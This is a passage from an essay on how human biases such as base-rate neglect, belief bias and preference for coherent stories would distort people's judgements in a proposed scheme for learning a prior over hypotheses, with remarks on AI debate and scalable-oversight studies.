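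The probabilities of single statements and pairs do not always determine the probability of the whole hypothesis. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, the statements "the first coin landed heads", "the second coin landed heads" and "the coins match" each have a probability of 1/2. Each pair has a probability of 1/4, and so do all three together. If the third statement instead says that the coins differ, the single and paired probabilities stay the same, but the three statements can no longer all be true. Similar examples exist for larger groups, so no fixed n is enough for every possible Z.

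Irving acknowledged that the assumption could not hold exactly and that he had no precise version of it. A precise version could not limit each statement to depending on a few neighbours, because anyone can write as many rewordings of a sentence as they like. Statements also can't be sorted cleanly into unrelated groups. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about tomatoes through a series of small changes, and no step marks the point where the two become independent. A Z with 1,000 statements has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so people could judge only a sample. Irving hoped that a careful choice of groups would capture most of the dependence, as people do when they reduce an argument to a few statements they can hold in mind. However, someone could make a hypothesis seem improbable by choosing statements that only look independent.

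Shah, discussing the problem with Irving, thought that ordinary debate between two AI systems might be enough. Suppose one debater says that P(Z) is 10⁻³⁰, because the first half of Z has a probability of 10⁻¹³ and the second half, given the first, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁷. The other agrees about the first half but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹, which makes P(Z) 10⁻²⁴. They keep splitting the disputed half until they disagree about a single sentence, which takes about ten rounds if Z has 1,000 sentences. One of them might then argue that "a husky is a type of dog" is 99% likely by itself and that nothing else in Z changes this by much, and a person decides who is right.

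Irving objected that the person only sees one or two statements, so the procedure seems to take the two-way assumption for granted. Shah answered that the last question is about one sentence given all the others. The person couldn't answer it at a glance, Shah said, but the debaters could argue further and quote from Z as they would from any long document. If that were impossible, Shah asked, wouldn't debate fail on ordinary questions too? Irving did not think so, because a method can work for some questions and not for others. Neither could describe how the rest of the debate would go, and Irving took this as some evidence that a workable version may not exist or may be hard to find.

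Shah's method works best when the disputed sentence depends mostly on a few others. If one passage on page 40 makes a claim on page 2 unlikely, a debater can quote it. But if each of the other 999 sentences lowers the odds of the disputed one by 1%, together they lower the odds by a factor of about 23,000, and no single quotation would persuade the judge. Evan Hubinger, who published the exchange, raises the same difficulty for a related scheme in which an AI system predicts what a person will come to believe. The scheme cannot correct an inconsistency that is spread across too many sentences for anyone to show it to a person.

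The probabilities of competing hypotheses also have to add up to 1. Irving imagines a very long ring of statements, where any one debate can cover only a small part. A debater could claim that whichever part is under discussion is highly probable, and no single debate would reveal that the claims are impossible together. The physicians who gave one patient's four outcomes a total probability of 164% made this error without meaning to mislead. Comparing hypotheses would not fully cancel such errors, because the experiment on college majors suggests that their size varies with the evidence. Irving proposes sampling judgements from all around the ring and lowering them where they add up to too much. Hubinger would let a debater point out what the opponent would have said in a different debate. Either check could expose a total of 164%, but the people running it would still have to decide which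 of the four judgements to lower.

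## Base-rate neglect

A base rate is how common something is in a population, such as the share of people who have a certain disease. Base-rate neglect is giving a base rate too little weight after learning something about a particular case. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that people who have it are nine times as likely to test positive as people who don't. Someone who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having the disease, because so few people have it, but many people would give a much higher figure. A hypothesis Z may include hundreds of base rates, and people have to use them whenever they forecast a case.

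### Neglect and under-reaction

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the disease example, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 99, or about 8%. The economist David Grether measured how far people depart from the rule by fitting their answers to the equation

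log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1. Base-rate neglect means b is below 1, and under-reaction to evidence, which psychologists call conservatism, means a is below 1. If a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the disease example, the person treats prior odds of 1 to 99 as about 1 to 10 and arrives at about 47%, an error of 2.3 nats. If b = 1 and a = 0.5, the person treats the likelihood ratio of 9 as 3 and arrives at 3%.

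The same person can make both errors. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) reanalyses an experiment by Griffin and Tversky about a coin that landed on one side 60% of the time. People learned how likely the coin was to favour heads, then how many heads had come up in ten spins. The table shows some of their median answers.

| Prior chance that the coin favours heads | Heads in ten spins | Correct answer | Median answer |
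|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 84% | 70% |
| 90% | 5 | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 7 | 98% | 85% |
| 10% | 7 | 36% | 60% |

With a 50% prior, the log prior odds are zero, so the error comes entirely from under-reaction to the evidence, and a is about 0.5. Five heads in ten are no evidence either way, so the fall from 90% to 60% comes entirely from neglect of the prior, and b is about 0.2. With a 90% prior and seven heads, people ended up less confident than the prior alone justified, even though the spins supported it. With a 10% prior, they gave seven heads too little weight, as the first row shows, but gave the prior even less, so they seem to have overreacted to the evidence.

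### How general the neglect is

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. For each sketch, the odds should have been 5.4 times as high in the second group, because the sketch's likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels. The average answers were 50% and 55%, which makes the odds only 1.2 times as high and puts b at roughly 0.1.

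People used the base rates correctly when they knew nothing about a man except that he came from the set, answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other. But when they read a sketch with no clue to the man's profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups. Benjamin and colleagues note that later experiments with uninformative sketches had mixed results, and some found no neglect.

In another well-known problem, 85% of a city's taxis are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports that the taxi in an accident was green. The chance that it was green is 41%. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel, 36% of people answered 80%, which ignores the base rate completely, and only about 10% came close to the right answer. Bar-Hillel proposed that the mix of taxis in the city seems less relevant to the accident than the witness's report does. People use the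 base rate much more when they are told that blue taxis are involved in 85% of the city's taxi accidents.

*The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) argued that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy. It claimed that people almost always use base rates to some extent, that how much they use them depends on the task, and that few tasks fit the simple framework researchers treat as the standard of good judgement. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), called the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard.

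Later estimates support Koehler's claim that people use base rates, but they also show that people give them too little weight and often under-react to evidence as well. Benjamin and colleagues report Benjamin's pooled results from experiments in which people draw conclusions from simple random samples, such as balls from an urn. When people saw all the evidence at once, b averaged 0.61 across 14 papers. It averaged 0.43 in the six papers with financial incentives, so incentives did not eliminate the neglect. When people saw the evidence in stages and gave an answer after each one, b averaged 0.88 and a averaged 0.53. These tasks give people exact numbers, which people rarely have when judging a scientific theory, so the estimates are only a rough guide to b in a learned prior.

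### Why beliefs may never settle

Benjamin and colleagues assume that a person's belief after one piece of evidence becomes the prior for the next. Under this assumption, someone who neglects base rates discounts all the earlier evidence again each time a new piece arrives. If a = 1, a piece of evidence followed by k others keeps only bᵏ of its original weight. With b = 0.5, it keeps less than a thousandth after ten more pieces.

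If no single piece can change the log odds by more than L, their total effect can never exceed

L × (1 + b + b² + …) = L / (1 − b)

With b = 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 9 for each piece, the limit is 81 to 1, however much evidence there is. Someone who follows Bayes' rule and starts from even odds reaches 81 to 1 after two pieces and about 3.5 billion to 1 after ten. If the eleventh piece points the other way just as strongly, their odds fall to 387 million to 1. For someone with b = 0.5, the same piece brings the odds from about 81 to 1 back to about even, so a single contrary observation cancels ten favourable ones. They are less certain on average than the evidence warrants, yet they keep changing their mind and never settle on the truth.

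The effect is much weaker at the values Benjamin estimated for evidence that comes in stages. With b = 0.88 and a = 0.53, the limit rises to about 16,000 to 1, and a contrary piece of evidence then lowers the odds to about 1,600 to 1. Nobody seems to have directly tested the assumption that each belief becomes the next prior, but two experiments found evidence against the main alternative, that people pool all the evidence and update once from their original belief.

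### Where neglect enters the training scheme

In the training scheme, people judge Prior(Z) and the forecasts P(y|x,Z) separately, and a computer adds their logarithms. The computer gives both their full weight, so base-rate neglect cannot occur at that step. It also counts every photograph in D equally, regardless of order. This is an advantage over having a person revise their opinion of Z after each case in D, since that person could keep changing their mind indefinitely.

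Base-rate neglect can still occur within each forecast. Suppose that, according to Z, 1% of dogs are huskies, and 90% of huskies but only 10% of other dogs have a wolf-like face. If a photographed dog has such a face, the chance that it is a husky is 8%, as in the disease example, but someone with b = 0.5 will say 47%. If Z is true, such errors lower its score by an average of 0.046 nats per photograph, or 46 nats after 1,000 photographs.

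A false hypothesis can avoid the loss if it agrees with the true Z except that it puts huskies at one dog in 9,802, or odds of 1 to 9,801. People with b = 0.5 in effect take the square root of the odds, so they would treat these as 1 to 99 and forecast every photograph correctly. Even if people found the false hypothesis a million times less plausible, it would overtake the true one after about 300 photographs. In practice people differ in how much they neglect base rates, so the search would probably find a distortion that offsets the neglect less exactly.

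The false hypothesis is off by a factor of about 100 on how common huskies are. If a program later applied it correctly, it would give a dog with a wolf-like face a 0.09% chance of being a husky, instead of the correct 8%. Correcting for base-rate neglect only after the search could therefore make the forecasts worse, so the correction needs to be in place from the beginning.

The search could also avoid the loss harmlessly if Z stated directly that 8% of dogs with wolf-like faces are huskies, leaving people nothing to combine. This works for a few features, but no Z could list every combination of ears, coat, tail and face.

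A forecaster who reads a long case x, such as a patient's medical record, from beginning to end may also give too much weight to the latest entries, as happens when evidence arrives in stages. Adding up the forecasts correctly would not fix this, because each one already contains the error.

People can neglect base rates in the same way when they judge plausibility. If most theories of a certain kind have failed, a person should start from that base rate and then adjust for what the particular theory claims. Another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments suggests that many people would consider only the theory. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., a tidy, unsociable student, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. The rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with other people's ratings of how closely Tom resembled a typical student in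 each field, and of −0.65 with estimates of the fields' sizes. More than 95% thought computer science more likely than humanities or education, although humanities and education had about three times as many students by those estimates. They did so despite having little faith in the kind of personality test behind the sketch.

If one in a hundred theories of a certain kind is right and people have b = 0.5, they overrate each such theory by 2.3 nats. This error matters when a theory from a field with a poor record competes with one from a field with a good record.

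### Helping people use base rates

In 1995 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed replacing percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in a population. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reproduces the numbers from one of their problems. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have a condition, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 people who test positive have the condition, or about 8%. The counts already include the base rate, so people don't have to weigh it separately.

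About half of the people in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's study found the exact answer with natural frequencies, but later research found lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs set out to reconcile twenty years of research on the method in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016). Their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, found that 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Despite this large improvement, a model trained to predict the typical answer would still learn a wrong one. The choice of forecasters may also matter. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

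Changing the order of the information takes less work. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study in which Krosnick and colleagues repeated the engineer-lawyer experiment. When people read the base rate before the sketch, the average answer was 53% whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the set. When they read the sketch first, the averages were 39% and 57%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.4. A forecaster could therefore look at the photograph first and read the relevant base rate from Z afterwards.

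Asking a question differently can sometimes remove the need to combine a prior with evidence. Suppose two new employees, Heidi and Tarso, are equally likely to be the better performer in any month. The chance that Heidi wins all of the first five months is 1 in 32. Once she has won the first month, it rises to 1 in 16, but Benjamin and colleagues calculate that someone with b = 0.5 would say 27%. If asked instead for the chance that Heidi wins the next four months, the same person should say 1 in 16, because no evidence bears on those months yet.

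*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) describes a model in which people can neglect how common a clue is as well as how common the outcome is. Someone who ignores the frequency of clues will underrate a rare one, such as pale blue eyes, compared with a common one, such as four legs. Asking people to compare two possible answers for the same case, such as whether a dog is more likely to be a husky or a malamute, avoids this error because the clue's frequency cancels. People can still ignore how common each breed is.

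The most dependable fix is to have a program apply Bayes' rule. Forecasters would estimate only how much more common a wolf-like face is among huskies than among other dogs, and the program would combine this estimate with the base rate in Z. This makes b equal to 1, whatever the forecaster's habits. Ward Edwards, one of the first psychologists to study these errors, was already designing programs to help people with Bayes' rule in the 1960s. People could still misjudge how much more common the face is among huskies, and someone has to decide which base rate to use. If huskies make up 1% of all dogs but 20% of sled dogs, the right base rate for a dog standing near a sled is unclear. Koehler's complaint that few tasks fit the textbook framework applies here too.

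Calculating with Bayes' rule is more reliable than telling a language model to follow it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that every model tested departed from Bayesian updating even when instructed to follow it. The larger models could, however, imitate Grether's equation with different values of a and b. Researchers could use such models as artificial forecasters with a known degree of base-rate neglect, and test a proposed remedy on them before paying people to try it.

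### Using base rates and condemning others for it

People sometimes use a base rate themselves but object when someone else does (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2019). *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. In one task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then revised it after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. For both people and models, the revised estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their other estimates.

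The answers were different when the question did not ask for percentages. After reading that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, 93% of people said the two were equally likely to be doctors, and the models gave that answer every time. Participants also read a statement by someone who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was on scales from 1 to 7. In one experiment, participants gave these ratings shortly after using base rates themselves in a similar problem about pilots. The median ratings were between 3 and 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude.

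Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the charge is weaker for the models than for people. The models almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would be a doctor, and "equally likely" would be correct. People thought that some nurses do, so by their own estimates the man was somewhat more likely to be a doctor. People may also have suspected the speaker of prejudice, which could explain a low fairness rating better than a low accuracy rating.

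A learned prior would probably imitate the disapproval. Judging whether a hypothesis is plausible is much like choosing which statement to agree with, and people making that choice rejected a claim that their own percentages supported. The model of conditional forecasts would imitate their use of base rates, because it learns from probabilities for particular cases. People could then rate Z as less plausible because it states a difference between groups, and still rely on that difference in their forecasts.

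Starting from a language model could make the disapproval broader than people's. People objected less when the claim was about butchers or firefighters, and their disapproval was not statistically significant when it was about construction workers. Both models' responses condemned the claim in all three cases. Training on more human comparisons that include such claims might correct this, but the model would still learn people's own disapproval. For hypotheses about groups of people, a project could also ask some raters for percentages and recheck any hypothesis that those raters had called implausible but that their percentages supported.

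## Judging evidence by what one already believes

Someone who neglects base rates gives prior knowledge too little weight. People can also give it too much, by letting their opinion of a hypothesis affect how they judge the evidence for it. In Barnes's procedure, this matters most when people assume a candidate Z is true and forecast cases from it. Many candidates will seem false to them, and one of those may be true. The data can show that it is true only if people forecast as though they believed it.

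### Supposing something without believing it

In Bayesian theory, supposing that something is true should change a person's other probabilities exactly as much as learning it. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested this with Princeton students and the 1992 American presidential election. One group saw on a website whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second state. Another group only supposed the first result, and a third was told nothing about it. The average estimates were 64% after learning, 53% after supposing and 51% with no information. Supposing had about 15% of the effect of learning, and this small effect may have been due to chance.

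In two other experiments, students estimated what was on one half of a card after either seeing the other half or supposing what it showed. Those who supposed were wrong by an average of 16 percentage points in one experiment and 21 in the other, compared with 9 and 13 for those who saw it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine what they would think if they really believed something. Students had no strong reason to doubt that Clinton had won a given state, so a Z that seems false could be even harder to suppose.

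The wording of the request may matter too. Bonanno argues in *Supposing and learning* that learning a fact is importantly different from asking what would be the case if it were true. Someone who learns that Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet* concludes that somebody else did, but someone who imagines a world in which Shakespeare never wrote it may conclude that the play would not exist. Bayes' rule requires the answer a person would give after learning the fact, so forecasters should treat Z as something they have learned about the actual world.

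### Accepting arguments for their conclusions

To forecast from Z, people also have to work out what it implies. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether conclusions followed from short passages, and told them to assume the passages were true. In one case, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It is obviously true that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this does not follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

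The table shows how often students accepted each kind of conclusion in the three experiments.

| Conclusion | First (24 students) | Second (64 students) | Third (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Follows, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Does not follow, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Does not follow, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed from the passage. In the third experiment, students had stricter instructions to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed, but they still accepted two thirds of the believable conclusions that did not. Choosing better forecasters might not help much either, because in the third experiment, whether a student accepted one unbelievable conclusion that followed barely predicted whether they would accept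 another.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations for belief bias in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. This misunderstanding should matter less in forecasting, where people judge how likely an answer is, not whether it is certain. Selective checking would mean that people scrutinise what a strange Z implies but accept without checking what a familiar Z seems to imply.

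### Rating studies by their results

Biased assimilation is rating evidence as stronger when it supports one's own view. The best-known experiment is in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). In it, 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it read about two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deterred murder and the other found that it did not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the first study's persuasiveness 1.4 and the second's −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1.

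This part of the result has held up well. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and found the same pattern. The more famous claim, that reading mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart, has not held up. The Stanford students said their views had become more extreme, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after people read the evidence has found this. The original experiment also had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people become more extreme, but not often.

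It can be reasonable to rate a study lower because its result is surprising. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and thinks that 80% of studies are sound. Sound studies report the truth, and unsound ones are equally likely to report either result. By Bayes' rule, a study that finds deterrence then has an 88% chance of being sound, and one that finds none has a 44% chance. The lower rating is justified, but the study that finds no deterrence should still reduce the person's belief in deterrence from 90% to 50%. If the person first marks the study down to 44% and then weighs it against the original 90%, the belief falls only to 78%, because the person has used the same prior twice.

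Belief bias also resembles a sensible habit, because in everyday life an argument with an absurd conclusion probably has a false premise. The students' instructions ruled out this reason for rejecting an argument, and so does the request to take Z as given. Forecasters should still use what they know about dogs, photographs and everything else that Z leaves open, but not their opinion of whether Z is true, which belongs in Prior(Z).

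### Looking for cases that fit

People also tend to test a hypothesis by looking at cases where they expect it to hold. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers rising by two" may test 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and never discover that the actual rule is any three rising numbers.

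Psychologists often call this confirmation bias, but Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that it is often a good strategy. Suppose that 10 dogs in 1,000 are huskies, and that someone's rule for identifying huskies picks out 10 dogs, of which 5 are huskies. Checking a dog that the rule calls a husky has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake, while checking one that it rejects has only about a 0.5% chance (5 in 990). The strategy fails in Wason's task because the true rule is much broader than the guess, so every case that fits the guess also fits the rule.

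Choosing which cases to test is therefore a bias only when the choice suits the problem badly, or when people treat a test that could not have failed as strong support. This bias shouldn't affect the search for the best Z, because the computer scores every case in D, but it could affect a person who judges plausibility by trying to remember examples, or who checks an AI system's argument by looking up the claims in it.

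### Counting the prior again

A person who cannot set aside their disbelief in Z will rate it as implausible, which is legitimate. But they will also make poor forecasts from Z, and these will count against it again at every observation.

Suppose a true but strange hypothesis gives the correct answer in each case a probability of 0.9, while a false but familiar one gives it 0.8. People initially find the familiar hypothesis 100 times more plausible. Without either hypothesis, they would give the correct answer a probability of 0.6. If they apply both hypotheses properly, each case favours the true one by ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12 nats, so it becomes more plausible than the familiar one after 40 cases.

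Now suppose they apply the familiar hypothesis properly but only half manage to imagine that the strange one is true. Their forecasts from the strange hypothesis are then 0.75, halfway between 0.9 and 0.6, and each case favours the false hypothesis by 0.065 nats. After 1,000 cases, the false hypothesis leads by 69 nats, of which only 4.6 come from Prior(Z).

If disbelief moves the forecasts a fifth of the way towards what people would otherwise have said, the true hypothesis still wins, but only after 95 cases. If it moves them more than a third of the way, the true hypothesis loses however much data there is. Disbelief would do less harm if people resisted both hypotheses equally. If each hypothesis had only 15% of its proper effect, as supposing did in the election experiment, the forecasts would be 0.645 and 0.63, and the true hypothesis would win after about 200 cases. But people probably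 find familiar hypotheses easier to suppose, and that unequal resistance is the serious problem.

A project could check for this error by comparing forecasts from people who find Z plausible with forecasts from people who don't. If both groups are taking Z as given, their forecasts should be similar. A large gap would suggest the error, although it could also mean that the groups know different things about the subject.

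### Content effects in language models

In a "content effect", the plausibility of an argument's content changes how someone judges its logic. Dasgupta, Lampinen and others (2024) found such effects in language models, both on arguments like those in the 1983 experiments and on another of Wason's logic puzzles. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) then tested ten newer open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning first, it accepted all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones. It also accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, compared with 2% of those with implausible ones.

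On average, a plausible conclusion made the model 35 percentage points more likely to accept an argument. The same calculation gives 39 to 65 points for the students in 1983, though the arguments were different. When the model reasoned step by step, the effect fell to 10 points. In Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21 points to 1.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found one direction in a model's internal activity that separated "valid" from "invalid" and a similar direction that separated "true" from "false". Shifting the activity along the true/false direction changed the model's judgements of validity. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affects a learned prior, but it could be a problem if the models for Prior(Z) and P(y|x,Z) share most of their weights. Training one to rate a hypothesis as implausible might then also change the other's predictions given that hypothesis.

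Stronger models are less affected by believability when they judge an argument's logic. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points in the four best models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 47 points in Llama 3.2 3B.

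However, the 47-point gap is poor evidence of belief bias. Poddar and colleagues counted arguments made of nonsense words as unbelievable, and many of these were invalid. On their mix of arguments, a model that rejected every argument would show a 52-point gap, and Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid ones. The result for the best models is more reliable because they were right at least 97% of the time in both conditions.

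A strong model can therefore probably work out what a strange Z implies better than a person who disbelieves it. But a model trained to predict that person's forecasts will learn the person's resistance. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this kind of reasoning, reduces content effects by converting arguments into abstract form. Converting Z this way would hide what makes it seem absurd, but it would also hide that Z is about dogs, which forecasters need to know.

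### What happens when people check an AI's answer

People who judge long hypotheses will probably need help from AI systems, and may then start with a belief about whether the system is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, a paper on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. One explanation was that people had exposed the model's mistakes by questioning it. On factual questions, however, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered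 by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy helps less as models learn everything that people know. The evidence that people used it is indirect, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. On questions about long stories, which people had too little time to read in full, the number of messages was unrelated to whether people answered correctly.

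In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People gave a probability, talked to GPT-3.5 and then gave another. They knew the model was usually right, and its initial answer was correct for three of the four questions. Before the conversation, half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers.

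Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its initial answer. The average probability they gave that answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their log odds moved towards it by 1.5 nats when it was right and 0.8 nats when it was wrong, so they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not clearly better (73%, against 69% for the others), and their probabilities were less accurate. The prospect of a bonus made no clear difference.

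The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, gave a second probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a third. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew it was usually but not always right. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

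The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful. Ten other people who did the research without any AI help also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study.

More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. An answer can contain many true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion, so checking those statements is a weak test. The first group of freelancers were told to spend any spare time verifying GPT-4's claims, which may have contributed to the rise in confidence. But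 confidence in wrong answers also rose in a second group, who weren't told to do this and earned $15 for each correct answer.

The study does not prove that confirmation bias caused the rise. The questions were hard, and online sources may have misled people in the same way whether or not they had seen GPT-4's answer. A better test would compare their final probabilities with those of people who did the same research without seeing the answer, but the study had only ten such people. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that the lack of improvement applies to the simple methods they tested and is weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Debate is a more demanding method, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tests it on judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change.

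People may guess an AI's opinion without reading it. Someone who rates hypotheses for a learned prior may realise that the search proposes the ones it has scored highly, and find them more plausible for that reason. Their ratings would then raise the scores further. Mixing in hypotheses that the search had scored poorly would make the guess less reliable. Recording people's judgements before they see any AI advice would not prevent them from guessing.

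## Preference for coherent, simple and familiar explanations

Someone with no prior opinion of a hypothesis may still find it more plausible because its parts fit together, it needs few causes, or it sounds familiar. Unlike most of the errors that psychologists study, these are often good reasons to believe something. A learned prior would give them as much weight as people do, and it is hard to tell how much they deserve.

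### How jurors build stories

Jurors hear more evidence than they can weigh piece by piece. According to the story model, a theory by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, they turn the evidence into a story about what happened and then choose the verdict that best matches it. Hastie and Pennington (1996) explain in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* that jurors accept a story partly for its coverage, meaning how much of the evidence it accounts for. Jurors also want the story to be coherent, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself or the evidence, fits what they know about how the world usually works, and isn't missing parts such as a motive. They become less confident in a story if another coherent one is available. In the training scheme, the conditional forecasts account for coverage, so people would judge Prior(Z) mostly by coherence.

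Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested whether making a story easier to build changes the verdict. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in the order of the events they described (story order) or in the order in which the witnesses had testified (witness order). The table shows how many students chose "guilty".

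| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Everyone heard the same evidence, and its order had nothing to do with who was guilty, so the difference between 31% and 78% is an error. The log odds of a guilty verdict differ by 2.1 nats, about as much as if one side had evidence eight times stronger. Forgetting does not seem to explain the difference, because people in later experiments remembered the evidence equally well in every condition (Pennington and Hastie, 1992, *Explaining the Evidence*).

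One result fits the theory less well. Whichever verdict they chose, students were most confident when both sides' evidence was in story order. Under the theory, two coherent stories should have made them less sure. Perhaps evidence that is easy to follow makes people confident in whatever they conclude from it.

If people judge hypotheses in the same way, a search could raise the score of Z just by rearranging its sentences. A project could prevent this by putting every candidate into the same order and style before anyone rates it. The preference for coherent content is harder to deal with, because only part of it is a bias. People are right to demand consistency, since a story that contradicts itself has a probability of zero. They are also right to favor stories that agree with what usually happens, since a prior should measure that. But when someone adds a motive to complete a story,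 they add the kind of detail that produces the conjunction fallacy.

### Whether coherence makes a story more probable

Philosophers have asked whether the coherence of a set of claims is itself a reason to believe them. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable (Erik Olsson, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If each witness is twice as likely to tell the story when it is true as when it is false, ten independent witnesses who tell it multiply the odds that it is true by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

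Laurence BonJour went further and claimed that agreement would have this effect even if each witness were worthless alone. Olsson proved that, given the usual definition of independence, coherence can only strengthen credibility that the reports already have. A worthless witness is equally likely to tell the story whether or not it is true, so one such report leaves the odds that the story is true unchanged, and so do ten.

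Lewis's argument also depends on the witnesses being independent. The statements in Z all come from a single search that selects them partly for how well they fit together, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one witness's consistent story. People who have learned from everyday life to trust accounts that agree may therefore trust a coherent Z too much.

There is another sense in which coherence does raise probability. Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring the coherence of statements s₁ to sₙ by

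C = P(s₁ and … and sₙ) / (P(s₁) × … × P(sₙ))

which is 1 if the statements are independent and higher if they support each other. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log P(Z) = log P(s₁) + … + log P(sₙ) + log C

so if the individual probabilities stay the same, a hypothesis with more coherence of this kind is more probable by exactly the difference in log C. For example, two statements that are each 50% likely have a joint probability of 25% if they are independent and 50% if they are always true together, a gain of 0.7 nats.

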